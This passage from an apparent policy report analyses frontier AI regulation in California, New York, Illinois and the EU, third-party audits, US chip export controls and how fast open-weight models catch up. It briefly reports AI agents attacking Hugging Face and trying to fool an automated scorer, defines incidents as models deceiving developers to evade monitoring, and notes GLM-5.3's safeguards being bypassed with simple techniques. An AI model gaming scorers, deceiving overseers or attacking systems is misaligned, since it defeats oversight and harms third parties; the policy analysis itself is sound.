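| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission |
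| What the public sees | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries where needed to reduce risk; full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No separate regular report |
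| Outside checks | Optional, but the developer must disclose them | Same | Yearly compliance audit | Outside model evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours, not the 15 days that CSIS lists.

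A developer that has trained a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year still has to publish basic facts about each release, report incidents and avoid false statements. But in all three states, the civil fines for breaking these duties apply only to large developers. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the EU's maximum for a company of that size is at least 15 times as high, so a state fine matters mainly for the bad publicity it brings.

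New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an agreed set of amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final text omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's SB 53 in smaller ways. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, such as capability thresholds and cybersecurity, while the RAISE Act requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The New York law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write regulations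 and consider adding reporting duties. California would need a new statute to do that.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement works more like a register than a licence. The company files its addresses, major owners and contact details, and is fined $1,000 a day if it fails to file.

The EU law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and a company that doesn't sign it must find another way to comply. The code calls for outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified people. According to CSIS, the EU rules cover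 more models than any American state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident the same way, as any of four events. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it.

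Under this definition, a developer would not have to report a theft of its weights until somebody was hurt. By then the state would have lost the chance to warn hospitals or power companies that criminals had the model.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is another difficult case. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so it could probably count only as deception. OpenAI's agents did try to fool an automated scorer, but it is debatable whether the scorer was one of the company's controls and whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code fits such cases better because it calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured.

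Incident reporting is weak elsewhere too. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The first year of SB 53

The public doesn't yet know how many incident reports California has received. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish anonymised summaries until 1 January 2027, when the attorney general's summaries of employees' reports also begin. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out useful details to avoid identifying a company.

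The fullest study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November. Its title describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check those disclosures. In the year after the law passed, hypothetical risks such as hacking by AI models became documented ones.

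Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still have to decide how detailed a company's framework must be and which incident reports need attention first. These are mostly gaps in verification, so for now California relies heavily on trusting companies.

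In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under California's AI safety law. In it, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier, from one to three, in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that this broke the law at least three times, according to Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

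OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. This answer is fair for cyberattacks, because the public got a clear rating, but much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the framework does not assess. Astra came out less than two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

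The Midas Project based its complaint on comparing two public documents, which is how disclosure is supposed to work. But it could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed the tiers privately and left them out, or had never assessed them. Companies may also wrongly conclude from the case that they should promise less, because a framework with fewer commitments is easier to follow. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks already hedge their important commitments.

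Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this dependence on outsiders. The advocacy group objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

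Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed SB 53's protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a colleague hide a bad test result might not qualify. "Illusion" is too strong, though, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of SB 53. The more serious problem is that SB 53's special protection for reporting dangers that break no rule covers only the narrower group.

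### What an audit adds to a model test

UK AISI tested whether Mythos Preview could take over a computer network. An auditor would check whether the company had run such tests on the version it sold, what its rules required after a bad result, and whether its managers had followed them. A company can have careful procedures and still produce a dangerous model, or release a harmless one by luck despite poor procedures.

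Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by a third party with secure access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security. The auditor also judges the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, which matters because a company can fully comply with a rule that is inadequate.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Such an audit should catch a missing risk tier and could establish whether the company had done the assessment.

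But the Illinois audit covers only the first of the two tasks. The auditor checks compliance with the law, which requires a company to follow its own framework but sets no minimum for how strict that framework must be, so a developer with vague thresholds and weak safeguards could pass. The law does require the framework to describe how the company takes account of national and international standards, so the audits may become more demanding if good standards appear.

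### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor took on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole organisation. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

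An AAL-3 audit would leave fewer assumptions unchecked, and an AAL-4 audit could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally possible yet, and the paper calls for research and trial audits to develop them. Even a good audit today therefore cannot rule out that a company has hidden something important. A law that requires audits still makes deception harder, because a company would have to mislead an expert who can ask for records.

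### Access, payment and lenient auditors

An auditor can find only what the company lets it see. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance documents and staff. Companies have good reason to protect some of this, since a leak could help a competitor or a thief. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that no outsider may read, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

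Illinois entitles auditors to all the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but lets the developer forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security. It can make the same redactions in the copy it gives the state, so officials may know less about a weakness than the auditor does.

Payment is a harder problem because developers choose and pay their auditors, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, which the companies they audit also choose and pay. Illinois forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but it does not stop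 a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

The remedies in Brundage and colleagues' paper go further. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, and people would have to observe a waiting period before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. Accreditation would exclude unqualified firms. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies, could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients.

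Assigning auditors at random, which Anthropic suggested for high-stakes cases, would deal most directly with the choice of auditor, but it needs a pool of competent firms and the field is still small. METR's investigators have admitted that wanting to be invited back affected some of their drafting. Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that could gain business from compulsory audits, including METR and UL Solutions, a product-testing company, though their recommendations would also expose those organisations to much more scrutiny.

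### Whether federal law should override state law

The Trump administration wants a single, light federal law to replace the states' rules, which is known as federal preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December the president issued an order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and proposed limiting some federal funding for states with burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, according to CSIS. The December order does not itself override state laws, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, so companies must still obey them unless Congress or a court intervenes.

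The administration's supporters object to the cost of complying with many different laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging "patchwork". Other states could make the laws more inconsistent. A Michigan bill, for instance, would cover developers based on their spending on computing rather than on training compute and revenue, and would let each developer decide whether and how to report incidents. A model also works the same way in every state, so one strict legislature could in effect set rules for the whole country. A federal agency can also test models against classified threats, which a state emergency office is poorly equipped to do.

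Illinois Governor JB Pritzker defended state regulation in July, arguing that states had to act because Congress and the president had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. The state laws also differ little so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states share one core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. A company can meet all three states' deadlines by reporting incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It can also use much the same framework and system cards in each state. The Illinois audit is the main extra burden.

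CSIS suggests treating the states as test beds. The states' most demanding proposals have failed, while moderate ones have become law and could serve as a blueprint for Congress. This is a good reason to wait for the results of the Illinois audits before banning state experiments, but a weaker reason to keep three separate reporting systems indefinitely.

The dispute is therefore mainly about what would replace the state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law that overrides them, while Anthropic would accept one only if it were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Banning state rules without passing a federal law to replace them would remove public duties and leave an unpublished federal framework that developers join voluntarily.

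The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York can let a company follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents instead of their own. In Illinois, a company could satisfy the whole act by following a federal standard, but only if that standard required independent audits at least equivalent to the state's.

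## Controls on chips and cloud computing

State disclosure laws depend on developers to report what they have trained. Controls on computing hardware can give a government its own evidence, and they can stop a developer that refuses to cooperate, even one in another country. So far the United States has used these controls mainly to keep the best chips away from Chinese companies.

### Why hardware is easier to control than software

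Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one company can use at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest input to govern because authorities can detect, withhold and count it, and because few companies make the chips.

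Detection works best for the largest sites. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Most are easy to find on satellite images, although an owner might hide one underground or inside a factory. The images don't show whose software is running, which has become a serious gap. For example, a data centre visible in Malaysia may mainly serve a company in China.

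A government that controls chip sales can decide who owns chips, and whoever holds a chip can cut off its power or network connection. But withholding chips from a developer doesn't necessarily stop it from using them, because it can rent access. The Chinese company iFlytek was renting access to NVIDIA's A100 chips through third parties as early as the first round of controls, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

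Chips are easy to count, but a rule also has to measure their performance, and manufacturers can design around that measure. The first American controls relied heavily on the speed at which chips exchange data. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that manufacturers could understate this speed, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could change later. Buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

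The supply chain is still most concentrated in lithography, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. NVIDIA designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Its position is less secure than ASML's because Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design AI chips.

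### What governments could do with the control

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways a government could use compute to regulate AI: seeing who is training large models, influencing who can get the compute to do so, and enforcing limits on what developers do. It could pursue each through chip sales, cloud companies or the hardware itself, though only some of these methods exist.

| Purpose | Chip sales | Cloud companies | Hardware |
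|---|---|---|---|
| See who trains large models | Sellers know their customers; an international chip registry is only a proposal | Checks on customers' identity, now compulsory in some overseas data centres | Chips that report their location or the kind of work they do; mostly research |
| Steer who gets compute | Export licences, in force since 2022 | Refusing or limiting customers, which US rules now encourage abroad | Chips that run only in approved places; not in general use |
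| Enforce limits | Refusing further chips to an offender | Closing an account; possible now, but no US law caps training | Chips that refuse to take part in a forbidden training run; research |

Cloud companies could do more, but Trump rescinded the 2023 order that had started work on requiring them to report foreign customers. The United States therefore now has stricter rules for some data centres in Malaysia than for those at home. Know-your-customer checks also rely on the customer's paperwork, so a shell company can pass unless the provider finds out who owns it and who will use the chips.

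Hardware controls would depend less on paperwork. One proposal would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Small groups of chips could still run finished models, but nobody could link thousands of them to train a new one. Another would make chips stop working unless an authority regularly renewed their permission. A third would require several parties to each supply a digital key before a very large training run could start.

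A government could use a remote switch of this kind against a company or country it disliked, and a hacker who took over the switch could shut down all the computers it controls, including those in hospitals. Sastry and colleagues warn about lost privacy, leaked trade secrets and concentrated power. They would exempt small-scale computing and use controls on compute only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.

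### From the first chip ban to the cloud

The export controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration stopped NVIDIA, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have also needed a licence to get such chips for their operations outside China.

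In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework would have set up worldwide licensing tiers and controlled the weights of some closed models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

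That announcement left companies unsure which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) describes suspicions that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get NVIDIA's Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) issued guidance that Chinese-owned companies needed a licence wherever they were, but that data centres acting in good faith could keep using chips they already had.

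Meanwhile the administration had made direct sales easier. On 15 January 2026, BIS began case-by-case review of applications to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing by a third party in the United States. The text in the Federal Register caps sales of a chip to China and Macau at half of its sales for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

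The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that these sales give China more high-end chips and so help it build better frontier models. It also calls cloud rental "a path of least resistance" around the controls. By early 2026, a Chinese developer could hope to buy good chips under licence and to rent better ones through the cloud without needing a licence.

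### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

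The BIS rule controls chips on their way to the data centre. It does not treat remote use of a chip as an export, because that would have raised the same legal doubts as the June order against Anthropic. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in, or owned from, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later.

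"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about

1,000 × 16 = 16,000

and the threshold is equal to about 750 H100s. If they ran at 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would need about four years to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B, but only about four months for one like DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough compute in one place for a model of that size. It cannot simply spread a larger job over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that operate as a unified whole.

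Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". They must also identify the end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The threat of losing future chips matters because the United States has little direct power over a data centre in Malaysia, but the data centre will eventually need new hardware.

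The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. It exempts qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries if the seller reports the transaction. It also formally removes most of the 2025 framework, including the export category for model weights. Chips that stay in the United States are not exported, so the new licence requirement does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents them there.

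The Remote Access Security Act would deal with that gap by giving BIS explicit power over foreigners' use of chips through the cloud. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature.

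### Early effects, and the bills in Congress

The best evidence that the rule hurts Chinese developers comes from people inside the industry. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually has a major release every six months, but it expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. That model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could delay it until 2027.

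These forecasts came from anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licences and rentals below the threshold. The market did react, however. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an NVIDIA B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind their competitors.

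Congress wants to go further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included three bills in its final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on course to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell chips are a generation newer than the H200, so the ban might not end the sales that BIS began considering in January. The package also includes the Match Act, and covers chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML as well as chips.

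The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would come closest to putting hardware verification into practice. As introduced in 2025, it would have required exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. This would help to detect a chip that someone had moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, but it would not reveal that someone in Shenzhen was renting a chip in Singapore.

### Smuggling, Chinese chips and allies

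Chip smuggling finally led Congress to advance the bills. US prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out chips in Southeast Asia, helped smuggle NVIDIA products into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NVIDIA's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and lawmakers publicly questioned him soon afterwards. A year earlier, NVIDIA had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, with the White House's support.

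Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in one place, with reliable power, technical support and a steady supply of replacements. Buying chips through intermediaries is slower and more expensive. Moonshot expects its release interval to double, which suggests that smuggling and licensed purchases are not easy substitutes for rented chips.

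China's own chips are a greater threat to the controls in the long run. In September 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese production at 14 or 16 nanometres. Making a phone processor doesn't prove that a company can make AI chips in large numbers, and production is much less efficient without ASML's best machines. But each new restriction gives Chinese developers another reason to buy from Huawei. If they switch completely, the United States will lose its influence over how much compute they have and much of its ability to see what they do with it.

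More efficient training also weakens the controls. Z.AI says that GLM-5.4, released on 23 November with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. American developers can use better methods too, and they have more chips to use them on, so greater efficiency won't necessarily close the gap between the countries. But it will eventually let a developer with few chips train a model with any given dangerous ability. Export controls are therefore better at preserving an American lead than at keeping an ability out of China.

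The controls also burden other countries. A Malaysian company now needs a licence for chips that an American company nearby can buy without one. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* predicts that tighter rules on remote access and AI exports would also limit innovation in the United States. Governments in Southeast Asia may accept the licences if BIS grants them quickly, but if it doesn't, they have the same reason as China to look for another supplier.

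### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Controls that keep Chinese models well behind would slow a rival, but they would not make any American model safer. An export licence depends on where a company has its headquarters, and BIS does not consider whether the company tests its models or protects its weights. The controls therefore limit how many chips a careful Chinese developer can buy, but not a careless American one.

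Supporters of the controls can reply that a lead gives a developer time to be cautious. A developer whose closest competitor is nine months behind can spend two months on tests or security and still be first. If the competitor is only two weeks behind, the developer would lose its lead with the same delay. The argument makes sense, and Anthropic's conditional promise to delay a dangerous model rests on similar reasoning.

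American developers have used some of their lead to slow down. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and later delayed a training run by six weeks, though that is only about a sixth of a nine-month lead. OpenAI's pauses are hard to attribute to chip controls because they followed incidents with its own agents.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not used more of the American lead over China for caution, mainly because they are each other's closest rivals. Being ahead of China does not let either company slow down without losing ground to the other. To turn the national lead into caution, the government would have to make all American developers slow down together by requiring tests or waiting periods. Instead, it has given up some of the lead for trade by opening the way for H200 chip sales to China.

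### Checking limits on research

An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would not depend on one country staying ahead, but each would want proof that the other was complying. Limits on chips alone would lose their effect over time, because developers could keep improving their algorithms and data. In the June paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) therefore asks how governments could check that nobody was doing forbidden research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and helped to draft a proposed agreement of this kind.

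The paper lists 28 mechanisms, and the ones that governments could introduce soonest rely mostly on people. Governments could protect and pay whistleblowers, interview researchers, use ordinary intelligence work, and require several employees from different parts of a company to sign statements that the company is complying. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough for such methods to be practical.

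Verifying what chips are doing would take much more preparation. Software could check a chip's power use and memory traffic for signs of forbidden experiments, but a realistic agreement would allow some kinds of training and ban others that look similar. Inspectors could also restrict chips to a list of approved models. The closest precedent is the technology meant to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor record. Scher is more hopeful about having inspectors or an automated system review the code for training runs on known clusters. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would have to reveal the algorithm to use it on a large, monitored cluster.

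Secret data centres are the hardest problem, and research needs few chips. About half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, roughly a hundredth of the threshold in the November rule. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

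The agreement would also be harder to verify if AI systems learn to do the research before chip monitoring is ready. While research still depends on people, a secret project has to recruit experts, any of whom might talk. If AI systems can do the research, the project will need only chips and a capable model. Whistleblowers and interviews would then be much less useful, and the agreement would have to rely on chip monitoring, which is not yet ready for use.

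## How long restricted capabilities stay restricted

In 2023, rivals commonly needed one to two years to match a new AI result. Now even developers who publish their weights need only months. The case for holding back a dangerous model assumes that only a few companies have its abilities, so a release gate is only as useful as what people can do before more companies catch up.

### How far open-weight models trail

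The usual way to measure the lag is to find the newest closed model that the best open-weight model can match, and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index limited to hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own hacking tests. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares general scores. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot practise on.

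| Measured by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public and eight private benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

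How long open-weight models take to catch up with the best models depends partly on what counts as catching up. For each day of its study, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag from the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months by this standard, and six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher.

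Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so on the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores have margins of error of several points, so the two models might count as equal on the looser test.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also omits some of the strongest closed models, which companies don't always release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on an unusual test in which models answer questions about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

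There is no clear sign that the general lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average was three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly less than in 2026. The lag in hacking did shrink, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the hacking lag had broadly held since July.

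Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are catching up. The length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Given a 4.4-month lag, closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla promotes open models, and small errors in either rate would change that date a lot.

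Even if open models always trail closed ones by the same amount of time, they eventually gain every dangerous ability the closed ones have. In July AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that the best closed models had made in April. By September GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had nearly matched it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and on three new test networks AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, which was five months older.

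### Four ways a capability spreads

A rival can make the same discovery independently. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made the April jump. Anthropic restricted its model to selected defenders, but OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through its API that same month. Anthropic's restriction therefore caused very little delay for an attacker who could get past OpenAI's safeguards. A release rule that covers every leading developer would address this problem domestically, and chip controls can slow developers abroad.

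As training requires less compute, companies with fewer chips can develop the same capability. Chip controls also delay this, but the delay shrinks as training methods improve.

Distillation is more direct. A developer sends a stronger model a great many prompts, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. The second model learns from these answers what the original may have learned through long and expensive reinforcement learning. A restricted release delays this. After general release, the stronger model's developer has to recognise the copying among ordinary traffic, which is difficult if the copier uses many accounts. Anthropic wants developers to be able to report such attempts to the government and to each other. Better defences seem to matter, since they were one reason Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was late.

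Theft of the weights reduces the lag to zero, and only good security prevents theft. Anthropic's framework would require regular attempts to break into a developer's systems, and would hold outside evaluators to similar standards if they receive versions with weaker safeguards. But RAND found that companies cannot currently keep out the most capable state hackers, so this protection works better against criminals than against governments.

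None of these controls stops a developer from publishing its own weights. Z.ai did, however, delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was a first for a Chinese developer, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. People who download the weights get the refusal training but not the screening and monitoring systems.

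In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. They published this through Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

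The US has so far not restricted open weights. Toh and Jain recount that a 2024 US government review found too little evidence to justify restrictions but recommended preparing to act if the models' capabilities grew. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing weights in China.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

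*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that a developer with a given amount of compute can build a better model. Because both happen together, the companies with the most compute usually reach a new ability first, and others reach it later.

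Suppose a small developer has a hundredth of the leader's compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the small developer can match the leader's present model after

t = ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years

By then the leader, using the same methods, can train a model that would have taken 100 times its compute at the start.

The measured lags are far shorter than 2.6 years, so efficiency gains may not fully explain them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 almost matched GPT-5's score less than six months later. In that time, a sixfold annual efficiency gain would cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.3. Distillation could account for some of the difference, or Moonshot may have improved its methods unusually fast. The GPT-5 figure could also be wrong. Epoch AI labels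 it speculative, and outsiders overestimated the compute behind Claude.

The performance effect is a good reason to watch the leading developers closely, because a dangerous ability will probably appear there first. It also gives defenders a chance to use a better model than attackers have. This can be decisive in cybersecurity, where the better model may find a flaw first. A better model helps much less against a biological weapon, unless people have used it to produce vaccines or other protection in time.

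### How much time defenders need

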